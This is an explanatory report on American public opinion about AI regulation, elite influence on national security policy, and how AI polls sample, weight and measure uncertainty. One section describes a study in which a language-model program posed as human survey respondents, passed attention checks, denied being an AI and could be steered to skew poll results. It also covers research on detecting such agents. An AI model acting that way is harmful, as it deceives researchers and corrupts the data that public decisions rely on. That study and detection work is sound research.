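# Public opinion on AI regulation and the influence of elites on national security policy

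## Public opinion, elites and AI policy in the United States

Most American adults think that artificial intelligence (AI) is developing too fast and that their government has done too little to regulate it. The federal government has so far responded with a voluntary agreement and no new law. Political scientists have studied such gaps between public opinion and policy for decades, especially in foreign policy, where much research suggests that officials, experts and organised interests have more influence than the general public. AI policy is partly a foreign policy issue, because governments treat some uses of AI as matters of national security, and partly a domestic one, like jobs and electricity bills.

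In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, a joint venture of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults about AI. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64% held this view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, a survey from earlier in 2026, asked more directly about regulation. It found that 65% of adult citizens, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, said that government had done "too little" to regulate AI. The Annenberg survey's margin of sampling error was 3.5 points for the whole sample and more for any one party, so the true Republican figure could lie slightly below half, although the narrow Republican majority on AP-NORC's different question lends the result some support.

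President Donald Trump has resisted slowing AI development, mainly because of competition with China. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, urged the industry to slow down. The next day, Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC13 Houston's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that two weeks later he said the country "is not going to be putting on brakes" and likened the warnings about AI to hoaxes.

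None of this proves that the public lacks influence. Congress struggles to pass contentious laws, and ABC13 Houston noted that even narrow attempts to regulate the technology industry had failed over the years. Voters may worry about AI but worry more about prices, or officials may understand the public's concerns but judge the danger from China to be greater.

### Public opinion, elites, salience and responsiveness

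Public opinion is the spread of views across a population on matters of government. Researchers know it almost entirely through surveys, so their findings describe how people answered a particular question at a particular time. The mass public is the whole adult population, most of whom follow policy only loosely. *Foreign Policy and the Electoral Connection* (Aldrich, Gelpi and colleagues, 2006), a review of more than fifty years of research, cites a survey from the height of the Korean War, when Chinese troops were fighting American ones. Almost a quarter of Americans answered "don't know" when asked whether China had a Communist government.

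Americans are more familiar with AI than they were with the government of China in the early 1950s. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 67% of respondents had used AI at least a few times in the past month, and 78% had heard at least a moderate amount about it. They still may not have views on specific policies, such as licensing rules for computer chips.

Political scientists use "elite" to mean anyone with unusual influence on policy, including elected and appointed officials, their senior staff, military leaders, experts, business leaders and prominent commentators. The term doesn't imply that these people have merit or agree with one another. A senator and the head of a chip company are both elites, although they influence policy in different ways and may want opposite things.

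Salience means how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, especially when they vote. A person can sincerely tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and then choose a candidate based on the cost of living. One old measure is the polling firm Gallup's question about the country's most important problem. The political scientist Gabriel Almond noticed that Americans answering it named international issues only after a war or crisis had begun, and in 1950 he concluded that they could not keep their attention on foreign affairs. Later scholars came to prefer a kinder interpretation, that people pay attention to foreign affairs when something happens abroad. If that holds for AI too, its salience may depend more on incidents than on warnings.

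Responsiveness is the degree to which policy changes because public opinion has changed. A government that does what most people want for its own reasons, or after persuading them to want it, is not being responsive. Popular complaints about government are often about whether policy matches majority opinion, which it can do without the public having any influence. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), for example, respondents in politically competitive areas estimated that federal elected officials make the decision most Americans would make 35% of the time.

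Elections are the most obvious way for public opinion to influence policy. In their review, Aldrich and colleagues argue that elections can do this in foreign affairs only if people hold coherent attitudes, can recall them when they vote, and have a choice between main candidates who differ enough. They conclude that when events and candidates make foreign policy salient and the parties take distinct positions, voters do use their views, and policy makers consider the likely public reaction.

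For AI, the last condition seems the least likely to hold. Labow reported that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked respondents to compare Trump with Kamala Harris, his Democratic opponent in 2024, on eight policy areas. The share who thought she would have done about the same was largest for AI regulation (24%). A voter who wants slower AI but sees no difference between the parties cannot express that preference by voting. This could change quickly if one party took up the issue.

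### Two meanings of the elite-public gap

Writers use "elite-public gap" for two things, which are often confused although either can exist without the other. The preference gap is the difference between what elites and the public want, and the influence gap is the difference in how much their views change policy.

Suppose 70% of the public and 70% of elites favour a rule requiring companies to let outsiders test a powerful AI model before its release, and Congress adopts it. There is no preference gap. But the legislators may have listened only to advisers and company lobbyists, and would have passed the same rule if only 30% of the public had supported it. The influence gap is then very large, but nobody notices because most of the public and most elites got what they wanted. Now suppose 70% of the public but only 40% of elites favour the rule, and legislators pass it because they fear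 losing their seats. The preference gap is 30 points, and the public prevailed.

A little notation makes the separation exact. Let M be the share of the mass public that favours a rule and E the share of elites that does, and suppose that the chance of adoption is

P = c + aE + bM

where c is a constant and the weights a and b express how far each group's views move the outcome. The preference gap is E − M. The influence gap is a − b. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.1, a ten-point rise in elite support raises the chance of adoption by six points, and the same rise in public support raises it by one. Those weights would be the same whether the two groups agreed or not.

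The linear equation simplifies real policy making, but it shows two difficulties that any study of influence faces. First, when elite opinion (E) and public opinion (M) rise and fall together, researchers can't separate a from b using past decisions, so they learn mainly from cases where elites and the public disagreed. Second, M may itself depend on E. If people take their views from party leaders or generals, a large b partly measures indirect elite influence.

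A single number for "elite opinion" would hide disagreements among elites about AI. The president disagrees with the majority of the public on the pace of AI, but several heads of AI companies hold views close to the majority's. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and government power to block the training or release of a model, while OpenAI's founders asked for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't.

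### AI as a security issue and as a domestic issue

Four features tend to mark an issue as one of national security: a foreign adversary, a military use, secrecy, and decisions made mainly by the president and executive agencies. Issues can be more or less about national security, and no single feature is enough to make them so. Tax returns are secret and trade disputes involve foreign governments, but neither is ordinarily considered a security matter.

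Each feature weakens the public's position. An adversary lets officials argue that restraint at home means defeat abroad, which voters can't easily check. Military use brings in specialists whose judgement outsiders hesitate to question. Secrecy denies voters some of the facts they would need. Where existing law lets the president act, Congress need not vote, so constituents have less to press their representatives about. Trump has openly relied on this last idea. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reported that he answered the calls for guardrails by saying that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT".

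Chip exports fit the description well. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, saying they could strengthen China's armed forces. Few Americans encounter this policy in daily life. Military use of AI, such as sorting intelligence or choosing targets, fits almost by definition. Tests of models for weapons risks also fit. Evaluators try to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and they have reason to withhold details that would help an attacker. The race with China is the broadest of the security issues, and officials can raise it in response to nearly any proposal that might slow an American company.

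The politics of child safety, jobs and data centres are different because people can see the effects for themselves, and states, courts and local councils can act without waiting for Washington. Data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, are the clearest case. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 49% opposed building new ones in their area and 21% supported it. ABC13 Houston reported that Americans of both parties were alarmed about farmland, water and electricity bills, and that politicians of both parties were distancing themselves from the projects while Trump continued to support them. Jobs are as direct a concern, and 41% of employed respondents to the same survey worried about losing work or hours to AI. When former president Barack Obama advised Democrats to campaign on AI, he spoke about safety, protecting children and where job losses would fall.

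International AI policy may also divide the parties more than domestic AI policy does. In a May 2026 survey of voters, reported in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans gave priority to protecting the public interest. Six in ten Democrats favored coordinating regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans preferred that the United States act independently. Some of this contrast may come from the wording, because it is much easier to agree with protecting the public interest than with coordinating regulation internationally.

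A general slowdown in AI can be seen as domestic policy, if it is treated as a safety rule for a risky product, or as national security policy, if it is treated as a concession to a rival. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, drew on both views when he said he wanted "some guardrails" but warned that losing the edge over China "would be a national security threat". Politicians therefore fight over how to classify it, and the public and the president may not be answering the same question. A person who tells an interviewer that AI is moving too fast may be thinking of a chatbot or a job, while Trump is thinking of competition with China.

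### The main actors

Resistance to binding rules comes mainly from the White House. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) described Congress as divided and inactive. Johnson spoke of guardrails, and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted immediate action to slow development, but neither offered concrete steps.

AI companies are subject to regulation, but they also provide expertise and lobby policymakers. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk signed a voluntary accord with Trump, who called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, listed its terms, which include internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. Such access does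 not guarantee companies the policies they want. Within a month Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that Washington had begun to lose patience with the executives and to see them as a political liability.

Advocacy and policy groups press officials directly, and some also run polls. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reported that the AI Policy Institute in Washington found 68% support for a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release. This result may well be sound, but a policy group chose the question. The larger independent pollsters include Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac and Ipsos. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared random-sample surveys by these four and Annenberg and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one.

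### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Polls can show how people answer, how the parties differ, and whether mentioning China is associated with different answers, but not whether anyone in government acted on the results. Experiments can test causes. If researchers show a party leader's message to a randomly chosen group of respondents, they can attribute the difference between that group's answers and everyone else's to the message. These experiments are limited because a survey lasts minutes, while a real political argument goes on for months with both sides talking.

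The most direct evidence on the preference gap comes from asking elites and the public the same survey questions. In some surveys, officials also guess what the public thinks, so researchers can distinguish officials who disagree with voters from those who misread them. The influence gap is harder to measure. Statistical studies compare many past decisions with what each group wanted beforehand, but the two groups often want the same thing, which makes their influence hard to separate. Histories of single decisions can add the order of events, such as whether a senator changed position before or after the polls shifted, but they can't show what would have happened if public opinion had been different.

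Most of the research on influence also predates the current debate over AI and deals with wars, military spending or trade, so it applies best to chip exports and military systems. Studies of domestic politics are probably a better guide to opinion on local data centres.

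## How AI polls choose, weight and count respondents

Pollsters studying American opinion on AI must decide which Americans to describe, find some of them, persuade them to answer, and correct for the kinds of people who are missing. Organisations that poll on AI do this in quite different ways. Most summarise the reliability of their results with one number, the margin of error, which covers only chance differences between the sample and the population.

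### Adults, registered voters and likely voters

A poll's target population is the group it is meant to describe. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys adult citizens, while TechNet (2025), a trade group for technology companies, polled registered voters. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which argues for public oversight of AI, often polls likely voters. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) reports the answers of 1,007 likely voters polled on 10 and 11 June.

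No list of likely voters exists, because pollsters have to predict who will vote. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Methodology* explains that its staff may ask people whether they intend to vote, how closely they follow the campaign and whether they have voted before. They interview a sample of all adults even when they will report only on voters, because they weight the sample to census figures that describe the whole adult population. Likely voters are probably the better group for studying what officials fear at the next election, but a claim about the mass public needs all adults.

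### Finding respondents

Quinnipiac still polls by telephone, using randomly generated numbers, which can include unlisted ones. Interviewers dial landlines and mobiles by hand and call unanswered numbers back at least three times. In May the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reached 1,316 adults this way, in English or Spanish.

Pew, Gallup, Ipsos and the Annenberg Public Policy Center use standing panels. Roser explains that they recruit members at random, mostly by writing to randomly chosen addresses. AP-NORC uses a similar panel called AmeriSpeak. Fox News instead draws names at random from a national list of registered voters. For its December 2025 poll on AI, it interviewed 746 voters by telephone and 255 online after texting them. All of these are probability samples because nearly everyone in the target population has some known chance of selection.

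People choose to join an opt-in panel, often through a banner advertisement or social media, and usually receive small rewards. Those who never sign up can't be selected, and the pollster can't calculate the chance of selection for those who do. Opt-in polls are faster and cheaper to run. AIPI finished its June poll in two days, while the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey took more than a month. Both advocacy groups and news organizations use them. The polling firm YouGov, which surveyed 2,064 adults about AI for CBS News (2026), builds its samples from an opt-in panel, as Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* notes.

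The word "random" in a methods statement doesn't show whether a pollster drew the sample from the whole population or only from people who had volunteered. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, describes all respondents as "randomly selected" and also says that they were recruited by text message and from a panel.

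People tend to give more socially acceptable answers to a live interviewer than they do online, so online surveys are better suited to sensitive subjects. But online-only surveys miss people who are offline, few of whom are likely to be heavy users of AI. SSRS, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's contractor, interviews a small number of its respondents by phone.

### Weighting

Weighting makes some respondents count for more than others, so that the sample matches the population on traits the pollster knows about. In AIPI's published counts, only 55 of the 1,007 respondents were Hispanic, about 5%, but weighting raised their share of the result to 11%, so each counted roughly twice. It cut the share of the 185 Black respondents from 18% to 11%. The strongest adjustment was for past voting. About 82% of the sample said they had voted in 2024, against 95% after weighting, so people who had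 not voted, or were not sure, each counted as about a quarter of a person.

Most pollsters weight on age, sex, race and education, and many now add how people voted in 2024. AP-NORC uses all of these and region (*July 2026 Methodology*, 2026). The online survey company Verasight (2026) also adjusts for party identification, and takes its targets from a running average of Pew's benchmark surveys. Opt-in pollsters therefore depend partly on other organizations' probability samples to estimate the makeup of the population.

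### The margin of error and the design effect

For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p gives some answer, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a pollster drew many such samples, the range from p minus the margin to p plus the margin would contain the true figure in about 95% of them. Pollsters normally quote the margin for p = 0.5, where it is largest and the formula simplifies to 0.98/√n. Halving the margin requires four times as many respondents.

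Weighted samples are less precise than this, because a few respondents with large weights can swing the result. The design effect, d, is the factor by which weighting and sample design raise the variance, so the margin becomes

margin = 1.96 × √(d × p(1 − p)/n)

When weighting is the main cause of the design effect, d, statisticians often approximate d as the number of respondents, n, times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of the sum of the weights. It equals 1 if everyone has the same weight and rises as the weights become more unequal.

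AIPI did not state a design effect for its June poll, but its margin of error of 4.2 points implies one. A simple random sample of 1,007 people would have a margin of 0.98/√1007, or 3.09 points. AIPI's margin is 1.36 times as large, which implies a design effect of 1.36², or 1.85. The poll is therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,007/1.85, or 544 people.

The same calculation works for any poll that publishes its sample size and margin of error. The table shows the results for the polls above and three more: AP-NORC (2026), an online poll in Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026), and *National AI Toplines* (2025) from Demand Progress, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies.

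| Poll | Respondents | Source of sample | Stated margin | Simple random margin | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, May 2026 | 1,316 adults | Random dialling | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| AP-NORC, May 2026 | 1,117 adults | Panel recruited at random | 3.8 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 1,330 adult citizens | Panel recruited at random | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
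| CBS News, May 2026 | 2,064 adults | Opt-in panel | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| AIPI, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Web panels | 4.2 | 3.1 | 1.85 |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | 2,257 likely voters | Web panels | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.35 |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Online | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Text messages and panel | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

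Napolitan News Service's poll has a smaller stated margin of error than AIPI's (3.1 points against 4.2), although their samples are almost the same size. Napolitan's pollster probably left out the design effect. Bryson Gillette also weighted its sample, so its true design effect must be above 1. Ranking these polls by stated margin would therefore favor the pollsters who reported the least.

The margin of error for an opt-in poll also depends on the assumption that the volunteers, after weighting, behave like a random sample, and the formula cannot check this.

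Margins of error are much larger for small subgroups. In May, AP-NORC reported a margin of 3.8 points for all adults, 5.9 for its 412 Republicans and 8.7 for the 219 people outside both parties. For the 55 Hispanic respondents in AIPI's poll, the margin would be about 18 points if the poll's overall design effect applied to them.

### When a difference between the parties is real

Comparing two groups requires a margin for the difference between them, which is larger than the margin for either. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in August, 45% of 654 Democrats and 38% of 510 Republicans interviewed in February and March expected AI's effect on the country to be negative. The standard error of that 7-point gap is

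√(d × (0.45 × 0.55/654 + 0.38 × 0.62/510))

With a design effect (d) of 1, the standard error is 2.9 points and the margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 5.7 points, so the gap would be statistically significant. With the survey's design effect of 1.68, the standard error is 3.8 points and the margin is 7.4, so the gap falls just short of significance. The calculation assumes that the design effect for the whole sample also holds within each party, which may not be quite true. Rounding also matters, because the unrounded gap could be anywhere from 6 to 8 points.

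The best single estimate of the gap between the parties is still 7 points. The data are compatible with any gap from about zero to 14 points, so the lack of statistical significance does not show that the parties agree.

The same interviews supported a firmer conclusion when the Center first published them in May, also as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It reported 47% of 646 Democrats and 35% of 519 Republicans, a 12-point gap that is well outside its margin of 7.3 points. The Center then changed how it sorted people into parties, and the partisan gap shrank by five points. The independent group grew from 115 to 162, partly because it now included people who had not given a party. Anyone comparing the partisan gap across pollsters, or over time, needs to know how each pollster treats independents who lean towards a party.

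Changes over time need the same care. The share saying that government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65.4% in the spring to 67.9% in the summer, but the 95% interval for the change ran from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2, so the increase may be noise. Opposition to local data centres rose by 11.8 points, with an interval from 6.9 to 16.6. The standing panel allowed the Center to interview 1,241 of the same people both times. Measuring how each person's answer changed narrowed the interval for data centres to between 9.0 and 16.1.

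### Missing people and careless answers

Most people pollsters invite never take part. If a share r of them responds, the error in an unweighted result is (1 − r) times the difference between respondents and nonrespondents. Suppose one in ten responds, and 60% of respondents but 50% of nonrespondents favour a rule. The poll would show 60% support when the true figure is 51%, and interviewing ten times as many people at the same response rate would not reduce this error.

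Weighting removes such an error only as far as the weighted traits explain it. Pollsters rarely weight on one obvious trait, use of AI itself. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, against 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. The pattern held after the Center accounted for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion, so the usual weights would not correct a sample with too many AI users.

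The effect is probably modest. In the summer survey, 21% of respondents had not used AI in the past month and 34% were heavy users. If an online panel had 10% non-users and 45% heavy users instead, the share expecting harm would be about 36% rather than 39%. Opposition to local data centres would barely change, because users and non-users oppose them at nearly the same rate. Online polls may therefore slightly understate pessimism about AI, although critics of opt-in polls often suspect that they overstate it.

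Some people answer survey questions without reading them. In the best-known case, which did not concern AI, a December 2023 opt-in poll reported that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (Pew Research Center, 2024) reports that when Pew put the same statement to 5,140 adults on its randomly recruited panel, 3% of those under 30 agreed. Pew attributes such discrepancies largely to "bogus respondents", who click through surveys for the reward and may claim to be young or Hispanic to get past screening questions. In an earlier opt-in survey, 12% of adults under 30 and 24% of self-described Hispanics said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

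Bogus answers distort rare opinions far more than common ones. If a share b of respondents is bogus and agrees with a statement with probability q, a true agreement rate of p appears as (1 − b)p + bq. With 5% bogus respondents who agree half the time, a true 3% appears as 5.4%, while a true 65% appears as 64%. Turning 3% into 20% would have required about 18% of the young sample to be bogus and to agree every time. The majorities in favour of regulating AI are therefore fairly safe from this problem, but results for young adults and claims that a small minority wants no rules at all are not.

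Careless clicking by young respondents may have affected AIPI's June poll. Only 44% of respondents under 35 supported a formal safety review of advanced models, compared with 74% of those 65 and over. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, adults under 30 were, if anything, slightly more likely than the oldest group to say that government had done too little (74% compared with 70%). The questions and populations differ, so the young people in AIPI's sample may simply dislike this particular policy, but careless clicking would also pull their answers towards an even split. AIPI weights respondents by whether they passed attention checks (questions with an obvious right answer), which should reduce the problem but may not eliminate it.

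Even sincere respondents can be inconsistent. About 23% of respondents gave a different answer when asked the identical question twice in one survey, according to PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate*, which describes evidence the political scientists Libby Jenke and Gary King gathered from 59 surveys.

### AI-generated respondents

Pollsters who rely on attention checks assume that a coherent answer comes from a person. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) presents a program that uses a language model to answer surveys coherently. The program gives the model an invented age, income, education and home state, keeps a memory of earlier answers so that later ones are consistent, and types each answer one letter at a time with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention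 checks. When told to type one thing if it was human and another if it was a language model, it always gave the human answer. Westwood also showed that an operator could instruct the program to push a poll's result in a chosen direction.

This proved that the fraud was possible but did not show how common it was. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, objected that a program that passes one survey must still get an account on a panel, build a credible history there and escape checks across many surveys. They also complained that Westwood had withheld the code. One of the five authors works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents, and another used to advise it. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

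Prolific then paid for a count of suspected AI responses. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the researchers flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers, but around 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Westwood pointed out that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outsiders examine its detection tool.

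Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) have the better evidence in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, because they first tried their tests on 211 people in person. Of these, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests that worked best. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% at Mechanical Turk, with Verasight at 8.6% and the survey company Qualtrics at 19.6%. Some of the failures must be people who pasted text or looked things up, and each platform's sample was small, between 76 and 205 respondents. The tests never caught an agent built with full knowledge of them, but that agent cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. That loss protects pollsters for now, but not against someone willing to pay to change a result.

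Dishonest humans may currently be a larger problem than bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the researcher Litman found people, often from countries the surveys did not cover, trading Mechanical Turk accounts and advice on getting into surveys.

It is hard to say how much this affects AI polls, because AIPI and Demand Progress refer only to "web panels", so readers can't tell where those panels fall in the range that Zhang and colleagues found. If 10% of respondents were AI agents answering at random, a true 65% in favour of regulation would appear as 63.5%. If someone had told the agents how to answer, it could appear as anything from 58.5% to 68.5%. Panels recruited by post are much harder to enter in bulk, because nobody can volunteer for them.

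### Who pays, who writes the questions and what they release

Sponsors affect polls mostly through the questions they choose. TechNet's poll of November 2025, the Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) and the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) share a heading and a style of project number, which suggests that one polling firm conducted all three. The Tech Oversight Project criticizes large technology companies, and ARI advocates AI safeguards.

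TechNet reported that 69% of registered voters thought a single national AI standard was important so that start-ups could compete with bigger companies, and that 55% were optimistic about how AI tools would affect their lives. A month later, 69% of registered voters told the Tech Oversight Project's pollster that AI would eliminate or reduce job opportunities, and 63% said it would expose young people to harmful content. All four figures can be accurate, but a legislator who saw only the first poll would have a very different impression of public opinion from one who saw only the second.

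Groups worried about AI safety vary in how they ask poll questions. AIPI's *New Polling* (2026) says the institute exists to educate people about the "urgent need for public oversight", and it has a sister organisation that advocates legislation. Its June poll put six questions in a row about government testing or safety review. But AIPI published the full wording with breakdowns by party, age and race, and several questions gave the case both for and against the policy. The poll found 59% in favour of government safety testing and 23% opposed. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which has no campaigning sponsor, found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The questions are not equivalent, but the comparison gives no sign that AIPI inflated its result.

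The Future of Life Institute's poll is harder to interpret as a measure of ordinary opinion because respondents first read long descriptions of "Expert-level" and "Superhuman" AI. These included a statement that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Just under two-thirds then supported an immediate pause until developers proved the technology safe. Bryson Gillette also reported answers that favor AI development, such as the 83% who called curing diseases a good reason to build expert-level AI.

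Public Citizen, a consumer group critical of the industry, compiled other organisations' polls in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026). The compilation includes work by Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac, so much of its evidence is good, but it omits TechNet's poll. Public Citizen goes further than this evidence when it claims in the summary that voters in both parties overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment. In the Future of Life Institute poll on its list, 57% rejected developing expert-level AI under current conditions, but most of those would accept it once it was shown to be safe and controllable.

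Sponsors sometimes publish results that their allies would rather not see. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank generally favourable to the technology industry, published a survey of 2,007 adults titled *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026). In it, 56% of people planning to vote Democratic in the midterms and 44% of those planning to vote Republican preferred leaving land undeveloped to having a data centre on it.

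Outsiders can't count the polls that sponsors don't publish. If a sponsor ran a poll as precise as AIPI's five times and published only the most favourable result, that result would exceed the true figure by about 2.5 points on average. The sponsor could gain far more by choosing among different questions on the same subject.

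## What surveys find on AI risk, pace and regulation, and how wording changes the answer

Independent pollsters also get different results depending on what they ask. Their 2026 surveys consistently find that more Americans expect AI to do harm than expect it to do good, that roughly two-thirds think it is advancing too fast, and that about as many want more regulation. Results vary much more for stronger views. Estimates of support for a pause in development range from 30% to nearly two-thirds, and most of that variation probably comes from the answer choices pollsters offered.

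### Overall views and the effect of a middle option

The five surveys that Roser compared in November 2026 show how offering a middle answer changes the results. In June, Pew asked 3,488 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose the middle answer. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,397 adults whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives, with no middle answer, and 55% chose harm and 34% good.

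The negative share was almost the same in both polls, but the positive share was nearly four times as large in Quinnipiac's. Pew asked about a feeling and Quinnipiac about an expected effect. Someone can be uneasy about a technology and still expect it to be useful, so the gap doesn't show that most of Pew's middle group are mild optimists. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked over the summer about AI's effect on the country in the next ten years, and found 39% negative, 18% positive and 35% "equal".

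The negative answer led in all five surveys, but the size of the lead varied. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by nearly six to one in Pew's survey, about two to one in Annenberg's and 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. Comparisons over time are therefore safest within a single pollster's series. Pew's ratio was about two to one in 2021, when it used the same answer options with a slightly different introduction.

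Pollsters can also ask about concern and excitement separately. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited. These add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults must have been both concerned and excited.

Americans are among the more worried populations. In its 32-country survey *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, Ipsos found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Translation also complicates such comparisons, because words like "nervous" may be stronger in one language than in another.

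### Which risks people see

Public worry about AI covers many subjects. Across its two 2026 surveys, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas of life, and respondents were more negative than positive about 12 of them. They were most negative about privacy (69% negative, 6% positive), followed by children's safety online and jobs. The exception was medical research, where 57% expected a positive effect and 16% a negative one.

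People give rather different answers when they have to name the risks themselves. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, described an example in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In an earlier Pew survey, 57% of adults rated AI's risks to society as high or very high. Pew asked this group, in an open-ended question, to explain why, of whom 27% mentioned the erosion of human abilities and relationships, 17% loss of control over AI and 9% lost jobs.

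Those are about 15%, 10% and 5% of all adults. Yet 70% told Quinnipiac in March that AI was likely to reduce the number of jobs. Both results can be right, because people answer an open question with what is already on their minds, while a closed question also picks up worries they accept once a pollster suggests them. The open answers are probably better for predicting which worries will influence votes, although people rarely list everything that bothers them.

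### Concern about human survival

The most quoted finding on catastrophic risk comes from the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, which asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those polled, 38% said they were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

The 73% figure reflects concern about a possibility, not how many Americans think extinction is likely, and the words "could potentially" in the question weaken the claim further. A respondent who put the chance at 2% could reasonably answer "very concerned", just as homeowners who worry about fire rarely expect one. Roser took the result to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten human survival, and the answers support little more than that.

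A *Politico* survey of over 2,000 adults in the same month came closer to asking about probability. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported that about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17% who were "almost certain". Another 22% saw very little risk or none. These answers are more informative than Quinnipiac's, but it is unclear whether "moderate" meant 5% or 50% to a respondent. The headline also overstates the findings, since people can think something moderately likely without being terrified of it.

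At the other extreme, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,604 adult citizens between 29 May and 1 June whether they agreed that "if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, then everyone on earth will die". Only 22% agreed, 7% of them strongly, while 50% disagreed and 28% were not sure. YouGov (2026) concluded that most Americans don't see AI as an existential threat. This is a mistake in the opposite direction, because the statement presents death as certain, so someone who thought there was a 40% chance of it ought to disagree.

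The three polls suggest that around a fifth of adults think disaster is close to certain and a clear majority think it is possible. The share who think it more likely than not probably lies between the two, but none of the polls measured it. Opinion may also have changed between the polls. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that worry had grown by late September.

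When Quinnipiac asked Americans in September which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Rules against misuse can differ a good deal from rules against loss of control, so answers to a general question about "AI risk" are weak evidence of which rules the public would put first.

### The pace of development

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% of AP-NORC's respondents in September thought the pace "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The share who thought AI was moving too fast was 63% in Pew Research Center's February survey (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026) and 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll in early May (2026). The table shows these results alongside two other poll questions about pace.

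| Poll in 2026 | What respondents answered | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing..." | Too quickly 63%, about the right pace 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
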